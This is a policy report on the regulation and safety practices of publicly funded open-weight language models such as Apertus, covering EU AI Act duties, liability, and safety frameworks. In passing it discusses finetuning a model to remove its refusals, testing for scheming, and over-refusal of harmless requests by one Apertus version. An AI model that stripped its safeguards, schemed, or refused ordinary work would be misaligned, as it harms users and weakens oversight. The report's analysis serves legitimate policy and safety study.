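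Information about a model can also change as it passes from the developers to those who build on their work. Rudi Belotti of CSI told EPFL that Apertus's training data was "not proprietary or copyright-protected but released for AI training". The developers used public text and removed sites known to have blocked AI crawlers, but most owners of the remaining sites never released anything for AI training, and much of the text is presumably under copyright. If the canton repeats Belotti's claim to its residents, it will be vouching for something the developers never promised.

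### Which developers the EU's rules cover

Switzerland is outside the EU, so the EU AI Act doesn't govern Ticino's internal use of the tool. It does cover the Apertus developers, because they offer the model for download in the EU. The Act calls whoever develops a model and puts it on the EU market its *provider*. Uploading a model to a public repository can count as putting it on the market, according to *Is the AI Act any clearer with respect to GPAI models?*, a summary of the European Commission's guidelines by the law firm Clifford Chance.

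A developer outside the EU can be a provider even if it never deals with an EU customer. If it supplies its model to a company outside the EU, and that company builds the model into a product for the EU market, the developer normally remains the model's provider. If the developer clearly excludes use in the EU, the company becomes the provider instead. So if Artificialy sold its translator to the Italian region of Lombardy, the Apertus team would be responsible for the model, Artificialy for the translation system, and the region for its use of the system.

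When a consortium builds a model, its coordinator usually counts as the provider, according to LexBlog, a site that republishes law firms' articles. For OpenEuroLLM, that would be Charles University in Prague, which would then answer to regulators for work done by many organisations.

The EU AI Act gives universities no general exemption. *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025) mentions full or partial exemptions for models made for research. But the full exemption covers only models made solely for research, and the Apertus team also licenses its model for commercial use.

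### What the open-source exemption lifts

The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* sets out the basic duties. Every provider of a general-purpose model must prepare technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers from outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

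Providers of free and open-source models don't have to write the documentation or appoint the representative, but they still need the copyright policy and the public summary. This exemption doesn't apply to models that pose what the Act calls *systemic risk*. Providers of those models must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

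The exemption therefore removes the duty to explain the model to those who build on it, which is the duty that would help a company like Artificialy most. This hardly matters with Apertus, because the team publishes far more than the law requires, but it matters more with a project that releases only its weights.

To qualify for the exemption, a developer must publish the weights and let everyone use, change and redistribute the model without payment. A developer doesn't automatically lose the exemption by adding a use policy. Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024, since updated) notes that a licence may include "safety-oriented" terms that reasonably restrict uses with a significant risk to health, security or safety. Slaughter and May's *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you?* adds that a developer may require attribution or require anyone who redistributes the model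 to do so on comparable terms.

Some commercial licence conditions disqualify a model from the exemption. Clifford Chance gives the example of a licence that requires companies to get separate permission once they pass a certain number of monthly users. Meta's Llama licence has such a term, so a government that adapts Llama and passes on Meta's conditions would probably lose the exemption. A narrow ban on using the model to give medical advice would probably be acceptable.

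The Apertus policy is harder to classify because its main condition is an indemnity. This doesn't prohibit any use of the model, but it exposes users to possibly unlimited liability in return for a supposedly free licence. Requiring users to share an email address is less of a problem, since the guidelines allow reasonable checks on who downloads a model. Apertus probably keeps the exemption. If it didn't, the team would mainly have to appoint a representative and put its existing documentation into the required form.

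### The thresholds in numbers

The Commission uses the amount of computation in a model's training as a rough guide to which rules apply. A model that can generate language counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵. The Commission is reviewing the higher threshold.

Apertus's developers report that training the first 70-billion-parameter model took 6.74 × 10²⁴ operations. The other figures here are estimates from the usual formula, 6 × parameters × tokens. For models that use only some of their weights at a time, the estimates count only the active parameters.

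| Model | Training operations | Share of the 10²⁵ threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5, 70B | 7.6 × 10²⁴ | 76% |
| Apertus 1.0, 70B | 6.7 × 10²⁴ | 67% |
| A.X K1 | 2.0 × 10²⁴ | 20% |
| LLM-jp-4, 8.6B | 6.2 × 10²³ | 6% |
| Prelude 9B | 5.5 × 10²³ | 5% |
| EuroLLM-22B | 5.4 × 10²³ | 5% |
| Soofi S | 5.2 × 10²³ | 5% |
| TildeOpen | 3.7 × 10²³ | 4% |

All of these models fall between the two thresholds. But further training could push Apertus past the higher one, 10²⁵ operations, without making it especially capable. Version 1.5 trained the existing weights on another 2 trillion tokens, which took about 0.84 × 10²⁴ operations. Two more training runs of that size would bring the total to about 9.3 × 10²⁴, and a third would take it past 10²⁵. The team would then have to notify the Commission and take on the systemic-risk duties, unless it could show that the model poses no such risk.

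Someone who adapts a model can become a provider too. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) suggest that this happens when the adaptation takes more than a third of the original training compute. For the first 70-billion-parameter Apertus, that is

6.74 × 10²⁴ / 3 ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations

Finetuning the same model on a billion tokens takes only

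6 × 70 × 10⁹ × 10⁹ ≈ 4 × 10²⁰ operations

which is about one five-thousandth of the threshold. An adapter would have to train on more than 5 trillion tokens to reach it, and Artificialy's translation data was surely nowhere near that. Even an adapter that does cross the line has to document only its own changes, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains.

If an adapter can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10²³ floating-point operations, unless the original model poses systemic risk. The threshold for Apertus is nearly seventy times higher. A developer that publishes its compute therefore spares adapters some legal uncertainty.

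### A small change that removes the refusals

Compute is a reasonable measure of how much an adapter has added to a model, but a poor measure of what it has removed. If a company finetuned the 70-billion-parameter Apertus on 10 million tokens of answers to harmful requests until the model stopped refusing them, the training would take about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations, roughly one 500,000th of the threshold.

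The company would almost certainly not become the provider of the altered model. The Apertus team remains the provider of the original, but its duties cover only what it released. So nobody has the Act's model-level duties for the version without refusals.

The Commission could decide otherwise, because the one-third rule is only an indication. The underlying test is whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. However, removing refusals adds no capabilities, and the Act doesn't presume that the unmodified Apertus poses systemic risk. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models adds little. Özcan and colleagues report that it recommends that developers concentrate on safeguards and documentation before release, since open weights are hard to monitor afterwards.

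Other rules still apply to anyone who builds a product on the altered model. The AI Act bans some uses and will put further duties on high-risk systems from December 2027. Fraud law still applies to a person who uses the model to commit fraud. But these rules depend on how the model is used, so a company that only publishes the altered weights could escape most of them.

It would also help to require companies to disclose when they have removed a model's safety training and to test the altered model before releasing it. This would cost them very little. It wouldn't stop anonymous users from uploading altered copies, but disclosure would warn a school or small firm that came across an altered model.

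### What enforcement has brought since August 2026

The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the duties for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, order changes and restrict a model's availability. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The higher amount applies, so a university that earns nothing from its model could in theory still be fined millions.

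Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that more than 30 AI companies had to explain how they comply with copyright rules. The Commission chose developers that had not published a training summary or had ignored its informal questions. It also asked some makers of the most advanced models how they prevent theft and monitor use. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, did not name the recipients.

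In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about safety incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also describes an open letter urging the EU to follow up its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines. The signatories object that the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves.

More developers had published training summaries by the time enforcement began. On 7 August the AI Accountability Lab counted 39 summaries, most with little detail, and estimated that about 20 models still lacked one.

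The office is unlikely to prioritise public developers with mid-sized models. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began, and the most capable models deserve most of their time. National authorities, many of them less prepared, will supervise most of the companies and offices further down the chain. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao Ya, 2026) reports that by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission which authority would be their single point of contact, although the deadline was August 2025.

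### Product liability from 9 December 2026

The AI Act provides for fines but not for compensation. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) deals with damage from defective products and now explicitly covers software, including AI systems. An injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

The new rules cover products that enter the EU market from 9 December 2026. Apertus 1.5 came out in July, so it falls under the old rules from 1985, while its next version would fall under the new ones. Each country also has to write the directive into its own law. Germany published its law in October, but Austria had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026).

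Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside a commercial activity. A non-profit that puts software on a public repository normally meets this condition. If a company then builds the software into a commercial product, the company, not the original developer, is liable for the software's defects. In the Lombardy example, someone injured by the translator could claim against Artificialy, or against whoever imported the tool into the EU, even if the fault came from Apertus. They probably couldn't claim against the Swiss universities.

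The exemption is less secure for some public developers than for others. The directive defines open-source software by its openly shared source code, so a project that publishes weights without training code may not qualify. Private firms such as Tilde, which plan to build products on their own models, could struggle to argue that their releases are non-commercial. The directive also treats software as commercial if it is supplied in exchange for personal data that serves any purpose beyond security, compatibility or interoperability. Apertus users provide an email address, which the team uses to send updates but also to record who accepted its policy. A court would probably not consider that a sale, but the team could remove the doubt by making the email address optional.

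Public funding doesn't exempt a deployer, because the directive covers products that are free of charge, including those made for a publicly funded service. A manufacturer can't avoid liability by warning people to check the output or by limiting its liability in a contract. An indemnity like the one in the Apertus policy can determine who ultimately pays, but it can't reduce the injured person's compensation.

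Courts can order a manufacturer to hand over evidence. If a case is too complex for the injured person to prove a defect, the court can presume one once the person shows it is likely. The directive gives the inner workings of an AI system as an example of such complexity. Anyone who adapts a model may have to explain in court how it came to behave as it did, so they have good reason to choose one with public data and code.

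The directive is of limited use against language models because it covers only some kinds of harm. People can claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. Financial loss, discrimination and breaches of privacy are not enough by themselves. Under this law, a patient who fell ill because the translator got a medicine's dose wrong could claim, but the resident who lost a permit could not.

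The EU's revised Product Liability Directive handles small changes that make a model dangerous better than the AI Act does, because its test doesn't depend on compute. Whoever makes a *substantial modification* and puts the product back on the market is liable as its manufacturer. Where product-safety law sets no other standard, a modification is substantial if it increases the risk and changes the product in a way the original manufacturer's risk assessment didn't foresee. A company that sold a version of Apertus without refusals could object that the Swiss team had foreseen this change, since it tested such copies before release. The objection would probably fail if the company sold the model under its own name, because that alone makes it a manufacturer. A hobbyist who uploads the same weights for free would be exempt.

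The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make other claims for damages easier, but withdrew it. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, discusses the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who wants a new attempt. One gap is the difficulty of assigning responsibility along the chain. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that by late October the parties were split over reviving the directive.

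### Korea and Japan

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026 and puts more of the burden on whoever offers an AI service. Companies must tell people when they are dealing with generative AI. They must also manage risks and ensure human oversight in "high-impact" areas such as healthcare and lending. Extra safety duties for the model itself start at 10²⁶ training operations, ten times the EU's threshold. A.X K1, South Korea's largest publicly backed model in the table, used about a fiftieth of the Korean threshold. Fines are at most 30 million won (roughly $20,000). The government announced a grace period of at least a year before it imposes any.

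Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 imposes no fines. The government can investigate cases where AI has violated people's rights and can give advice, and it expects developers to cooperate. Someone harmed by a product built on LLM-jp-4 would have to rely on ordinary civil law.

### Deleting a person from a model

People may want their personal data removed from a model. Under European and Swiss data protection law, responsibility lies with the *controller*, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. The use policy for the first Apertus, quoted in a thread on the Open Source Initiative's forum, makes every user an "independent controller". Each organisation that runs the model, including the universities, is therefore responsible for its own copy.

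The universities promised users of the first version a file of hashes for filtering such data out of the model's output. For Apertus 1.5, swiss-ai provides no filter and relies instead on releasing new weights at least twice a year.

Suppose a woman in Lugano finds in January 2027 that Apertus links her name to a crime she didn't commit. With an output filter, CSI could block the claim in its existing copy of the model as soon as it had the updated filter file. Without a filter, she has to wait for the Apertus team to release new weights, for Artificialy to finetune them, and for CSI to install the result. Even then, the new model may still generate the claim if the team trained it from the old weights.

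A filter hides the data without removing it from the weights. In a translation service, it might also delete the woman's name from a letter about her own tax bill. A filter that recognised the false claim and not just the name would avoid this, but simple hashes can't do that. Until developers can reliably remove information from a trained model, they should offer both a filter and new weights, and let deployers decide where the filter makes sense.

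Old copies of the model remain in use, and the universities can't delete them. Under the first version's policy, the woman would have to contact every organisation that runs one, but she would have no way to find out who they are. Her data may also remain in the public datasets used for training, so swiss-ai tells people to contact the owners of those datasets as well.

### Reporting a fault

Anyone who finds a fault in Apertus can report it through the project's contact page or an email address on the swiss-ai model page, which also lists contacts for privacy and copyright requests. The model page gives no deadline for replies and doesn't link to a public list of confirmed faults. Such a list would be easy to keep and would help developers who adapt the model, since a weakness that Artificialy finds in the 8-billion-parameter version probably affects everyone else who has finetuned it.

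The EU's AI Office also takes complaints through a tool for the public, a confidential channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build on a general-purpose model. As Gao Ya explains, these companies can complain about a provider's technical documentation, copyright policy or cybersecurity. But a company that builds on an open-source model can't demand documentation that the model's provider is exempt from writing.

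These channels are not much use to an official in Ticino who notices a missing "not". The official's report would have to go through CSI and Artificialy to reach the Apertus team, which would then have to write to the people who downloaded the model. Anyone who got the weights from an unofficial copy wouldn't be on the mailing list.

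## Do public developers handle misuse and alignment differently from commercial labs?

Most public developers have no written rules about which risks would stop them from releasing a model. The leading American companies have such rules, although several have recently weakened them. But companies differ from one another at least as much as they differ from public developers, and some that publish their models' weights have none either.

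### Who can stop a release

A *safety framework* is a written commitment, made in advance, that names the dangerous abilities a developer will test for, the results that would count as too risky, and what the developer will do if it gets them. For example, a developer might commit not to publish a model that can guide a beginner through growing a dangerous virus. Without such a document, the people who want to release a model decide what counts as too risky after they have seen the test results.

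None of the main university-led projects and research consortia appears to have published a safety framework. Apertus comes closest, with a formal release review and an appendix in which Xu and colleagues set out how far their work covers the risks in common AI security frameworks. But the team keeps the criteria for its weapons tests private, so outsiders can't tell what result would have stopped the release. The provision on safety frameworks in the EU's code of practice applies only to developers of models with systemic risk, so it doesn't cover the Apertus team.

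State-backed developers in the Gulf have gone a little further. The Technology Innovation Institute, the Abu Dhabi government body behind Falcon, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in 2024. Signatories promised to publish thresholds for unacceptable risk by February 2025, but the institute apparently missed that deadline. G42, an Abu Dhabi company that has state investors and helped build K2-Think, is a borderline case of a public developer, but it did publish a framework, with thresholds for biological weapons and cyberattacks.

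A framework also needs someone with the power to enforce it. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), OpenAI's leadership can override the company's Safety Advisory Group, and it is unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a release over its executives' objections.

### How the companies score

Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators for that index, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. They graded no public developer, so Apertus and LLM-jp have no comparable scores.

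| Company | Weights | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Closed | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B |
| OpenAI | Mostly closed | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | Mostly closed | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C- |
| Meta | Published for Llama | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | Mostly published | D- (0.88) | F | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | Often published | D- (0.87) | F | D- | D- |
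| xAI | Mostly closed | F (0.65) | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | Published | F (0.47) | F | F | F |
| Mistral | Often published | F (0.33) | F | F | F |

The four companies that mostly keep their weights closed average 1.90, and the five known for publishing weights average 0.77. Part of that gap comes from how the experts graded. One indicator is whether a company protects its safeguards against finetuning, which a developer of open weights can hardly do. The five companies that answered the institute's survey also received the five highest scores, so the others may have lost marks because they didn't describe their practices.

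The gap between open-weight and closed companies is probably still real. Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral have no full safety framework, and the experts criticise Mistral's leaders for playing down the risks of advanced AI. xAI is the exception among the closed companies because its framework does not tie dangerous test results to release decisions.

Even the better frameworks have become less strict. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped their promises to pause unilaterally if a model came close to a limit. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Most public developers could keep such a promise more easily, because they don't lose customers or investors if a model is six months late. That is less true of South Korea's programme, which is meant to compete with the leading developers.

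### Outside testers and monitoring

The leading closed companies give some outsiders deeper access than any public developer has reported giving before a release, but they control what those outsiders may publish. For example, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers.

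Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to permanently host evaluators from several organisations. They would have access similar to that of its internal risk teams, check safety practices and report incidents.

Apertus has almost the opposite arrangement. The government bodies that had early access to version 1.5 have not published their findings, but anyone could test the model after its release and publish the results without asking the developers. This public testing is better for finding faults in general, but it comes too late to stop a dangerous release.

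Companies have a clear advantage in monitoring the models they host. OpenAI regularly reports on malicious users it has stopped. The Apertus team knows much less about its users. Swissinfo reports that Apertus has had more than four million downloads, while its community lead knows of at least 70 outside deployments and more than a hundred adapted versions. Many downloads are repeats or automated, so the number of unknown users is much smaller than four million. The team has no way to count them.

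### Staff and money

Tan, Jackson and colleagues (2025), in *Airbus for AI*, put a typical public investment in a new model at $30 million. They argue that this is too little to compete with the leading companies, and that national laboratories also lack risk capital and product skills.

Public developers fund safety work from the same limited budget as everything else. Apertus 1.5 has a core team of 23 people and a much larger group of contributors, and their work ranges from collecting images to testing for weapons knowledge. Lu and colleagues list *red-teaming*, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, among the skills that public projects need but struggle to find. Companies offer the best engineers pay similar to that of professional athletes, and losing one lead architect can delay a project by months.

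A small safety team costs little compared with training. Lu and colleagues put Ai2's Olmo 3.1 at about 1.4 million chip-hours and $2.75 million, or roughly $2 per chip-hour. At that price, the 6 million chip-hours used for the first large Apertus model would cost about $12 million. Five safety researchers at an assumed $200,000 each would cost $1 million a year, a twelfth as much. A public project might struggle to hire them, but it can't easily argue that their salaries would have made training unaffordable.

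Some safety work, such as human uplift trials, is much more expensive than the rest. In these trials, one group of people attempts a dangerous task, or a harmless stand-in for it, with the model's help while another group works without the model. The *AI Safety Index* counts them as part of good risk assessment. The trials need many participants and specialist supervision, so a university project would probably have to rely on a government laboratory.

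### What they study about alignment

Companies and public developers also work on different alignment problems. Anthropic tests its models for scheming (secretly pursuing goals their developers did not intend) and for the ability to do AI research on their own. Public developers mostly study how to give a model agreed values, suppress memorised text or keep dangerous knowledge out of the weights. This makes sense for models that are still bad at long tasks, because a model that loses track after a few steps is unlikely to carry out a secret plan.

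Open projects give outside researchers material they rarely get from companies. For Apertus 1.5, Xu and colleagues published a copy of the model after each stage of post-training, along with the answers and preference pairs used to train it. Researchers can investigate why the 8-billion-parameter version began to refuse so many harmless-sounding requests by comparing the copies from before and after preference training, then looking for the cause in the training pairs. With a closed model, only the company's staff or invited guests could do that.

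Some consortia give alignment little attention. OpenEuroLLM's *First year progress and next steps* (2026) describes work on computing infrastructure, datasets, small test models and evaluation tools, but no safety or alignment milestone. The 20-member consortium said it still needed more computing time for its final models. Nine months later, it released Prelude 9B without any safety training, which suggests that it hadn't simply been waiting for a model to align.

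The companies' lead in alignment research shouldn't inspire much confidence. They score lowest in the index on existential safety, which covers plans for controlling highly advanced AI. Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest grade in that category, a D+.

### Four possible explanations

Public developers may do less about misuse because their mandate gives them other priorities, because they have little money, because their models are too weak to be very dangerous, or because nobody can control open weights. All four reasons apply to Apertus and none to Anthropic, so comparing the two can't show which reasons matter, and other developers make better test cases.

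| Developer | Public mandate | Large budget | Among the strongest models | Open weights | Safety practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Yes | No | No | Yes | Charter and manual tests, no framework |
| Ai2 | No | No | No | Yes | Trains OLMo against jailbreaks |
| Hugging Face | No | Moderate | No | Yes | SmolLM3 complied with about half of HarmBench's harmful requests |
| Technology Innovation Institute | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Signed the Seoul commitments |
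| Mistral | No | Yes | No | Often | No full framework |
| DeepSeek | No | Yes | Among open models | Yes | No framework |
| OpenAI, for gpt-oss | No | Yes | Among open models | Yes | Trained a copy to be dangerous before release |
| xAI | No | Yes | Yes | Rarely | Framework with little force |

Developers can't monitor or recall a model once they have published its weights, but that doesn't explain weak safety training or a lack of tests. Ai2 trains its models against jailbreaks even though they are as open as Apertus, and OpenAI tested gpt-oss more severely because it was going to publish the weights. Keeping the weights closed doesn't make a company careful either, as xAI shows.

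Small budgets explain why public developers run few expensive tests, but not why they have no safety framework, which a few people can write in a few weeks. Mistral has raised more than a billion euros from investors and still has no full framework. Money doesn't seem to be the main obstacle for the Gulf projects either, since the Technology Innovation Institute trained one of its Falcon models on 4,096 chips, as many as were used for the first large Apertus model.

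Lower capability is a better explanation for the missing thresholds. A rule about models that can help a beginner build a biological weapon may seem pointless to a team whose model writes incomplete recipes. But weak models can still produce fraud, abuse and biased answers, so low capability doesn't justify skipping tests for those, as the EuroLLM and Soofi teams apparently did. High capability doesn't guarantee caution, since DeepSeek has had some of the strongest open models but no framework.

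The public mandate best explains public developers' priorities. Lu and colleagues describe Apertus as responsible because of its openness, transparent design, respect for data owners and broad coverage of languages, but don't mention preventing misuse. Tan and colleagues add that national laboratories are very sensitive to legal risk, especially over copyright. A newspaper can find its articles in published training data and sue the university, whereas a scam victim will rarely learn which model wrote the email. So a university has a strong practical reason to spend more on honoring opt-outs than on preventing jailbreaks, even if misuse could cause more harm.

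That leaves much of the variation unexplained. Ai2 and Hugging Face both publish small models with their data, have no sovereign mandate and are far from the frontier, but Ai2's researchers have put much more work into refusals. The most likely reason is that Ai2 had people who wanted to work on safety. A public funder could change a project's priorities by requiring a safety framework and paying for a safety team, without waiting for a larger budget or a stronger model.

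### Building a model or adapting one

Some policy researchers think governments shouldn't train their own models. The Tony Blair Institute argues in *Open Source* (2026) that national models built from scratch often waste resources because they soon fall behind. It wants governments to fund programmes that adapt, deploy and govern existing open models. Ukraine is taking this approach by finetuning Google's Gemma. Its acting digital minister, Oleksandr Bornyakov, writes in the report's foreword that "sovereignty means owning the adaptation layer".

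Adapting an existing model takes far less computing power than training one from scratch. Lu and colleagues list about 76,000 chip-hours for a 70-billion-parameter SEA-LION based on Llama, and about 6 million, nearly 80 times as many, for the Apertus model of the same size. AI Singapore trained its first, small models from scratch, partly because the early Llama licence ruled out commercial use. It switched to adapting other developers' models when better licences became available and full pretraining became impractical with the text it could legally use.

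A government that adapts a model can still choose its refusals, its values and the guardrails around it, and could spend some of the savings on testing. But it doesn't control pretraining, so it can't stop the model from learning dangerous biology at that stage, and it usually can't search the original data for planted text. Baker argues more broadly that running a Chinese open model on European computers doesn't give a government knowledge of how the developer made it, or staff who could maintain it if the developer stopped. Baker therefore wants governments that adopt such models to plan how they would stop using them.

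The case for adapting an existing model is strong when a ministry needs a translator or a chatbot, because most of the risks depend on how the ministry sets up and tests the system. The case is weaker for safety research, which needs some models whose pretraining outsiders can inspect and change. If every public developer adapted Gemma or Qwen, nobody outside the companies could test whether data filtering works at the scale of those models. A few well-funded public projects could pretrain models for everyone else to adapt, as AI Singapore has adapted Apertus.

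Tan and colleagues propose a more ambitious version, in which several countries would combine their projects in one public company modelled on the aircraft maker Airbus. They want to start with four laboratories because a large consortium can't make decisions quickly. A joint company could afford a proper safety team and would need only one framework. But it would aim to build models that compete with the best, so limited capability would no longer serve as a safeguard.

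### How long will weaker models justify lighter safeguards?

Comparing training compute gives a rough idea of how soon public models could match today's leading ones. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the company's models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. That is at most about 15 times the 6.74 × 10²⁴ operations used for the first 70-billion-parameter Apertus. Anthropic's figure includes post-training, as the forum user backslashN notes in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026).

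Developers also learn to get more from the same amount of computation. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and colleagues estimated that this efficiency grows about sixfold a year. If a public developer benefited from all of that growth and used no more computation than before, the time it needed to make up a 15-fold difference would be

t = ln(10²⁶ / (6.74 × 10²⁴)) / ln 6 = ln 14.8 / ln 6 ≈ 1.5 years

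or about 18 months, which means the middle of 2028. The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Assumption | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Efficiency grows sixfold a year | 18 months |
| Sixfold, and the public developer doubles its computation | 13 months |
| Only threefold growth reaches public developers | 29 months |
| Only twofold growth reaches them | 47 months |
| Sixfold, but the company's model took 5 × 10²⁶ operations | 29 months |

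The last row matters because Kaplan's statement covers most but not all of Anthropic's models. A reply to backslashN's post points out that the strongest ones, Mythos and Fable, may have used more.

A publicly funded model that matched Mythos in 2028 could be dangerous even though companies would have better models by then. According to the Future of Life Institute, Mythos found thousands of unknown security flaws, including some in nearly every major operating system and browser, and wrote working attacks for as little as $50 each. Publishing the weights of a model with that ability would be a serious decision. The argument that release adds little marginal risk would hold only if equally capable weights were already available.

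Public developers will probably take longer than 18 months, though. Lu and colleagues note that many of the most effective training techniques are secret or poorly documented. Computation is also not the only cause of the gap. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations by the usual formula (6 × 37 billion active parameters × 14.8 trillion tokens), half as many as the first large Apertus. Yet DeepSeek V3 came out nine months earlier and was much better at mathematics and programming. DeepSeek published many of its methods, so some of that advantage should be easy to copy.

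Data also limits what public developers can do. One that respects opt-outs and restrictive licences can't use a new method that depends on text it has excluded. The SEA-LION team found that buying more text has also become harder, because well-known copyright lawsuits have led owners to expect higher prices.

Post-training may hold public developers back the most. Kaplan explains that reinforcement learning is the stage that teaches models to solve scientific problems and write code. It requires large collections of tasks, people who know how to design them, and a lot of trial and error. Epoch AI, a research group that Lu and colleagues cite, estimates that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times as much computation as the final training run. Public computing centres would struggle to provide that, since Apertus already uses a significant part of Switzerland's public capacity, which it has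 to share with other scientists.

A government that adapts an existing model immediately gets most of that model's abilities, including any dangerous ones. A ministry that finetunes the strongest open-weight model from China, for example, can't justify light testing by saying that publicly funded models are weak. Publishing the adapted version may still add little risk if the original is already online.

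For projects that train from scratch, the next major release is a sensible deadline for a framework. Swissinfo reports that Apertus 2.0 is due in 2027, which is earlier than the fastest estimate in the table. Özcan and colleagues want developers to publish weights only with credible evidence that they can manage the risks. The Apertus team could apply this by setting a trigger now, such as the ability to complete a multi-step cyberattack in a test without help. Any candidate model that reached the trigger would need a worst-case test and a published opinion from an outside laboratory before the team released its weights.
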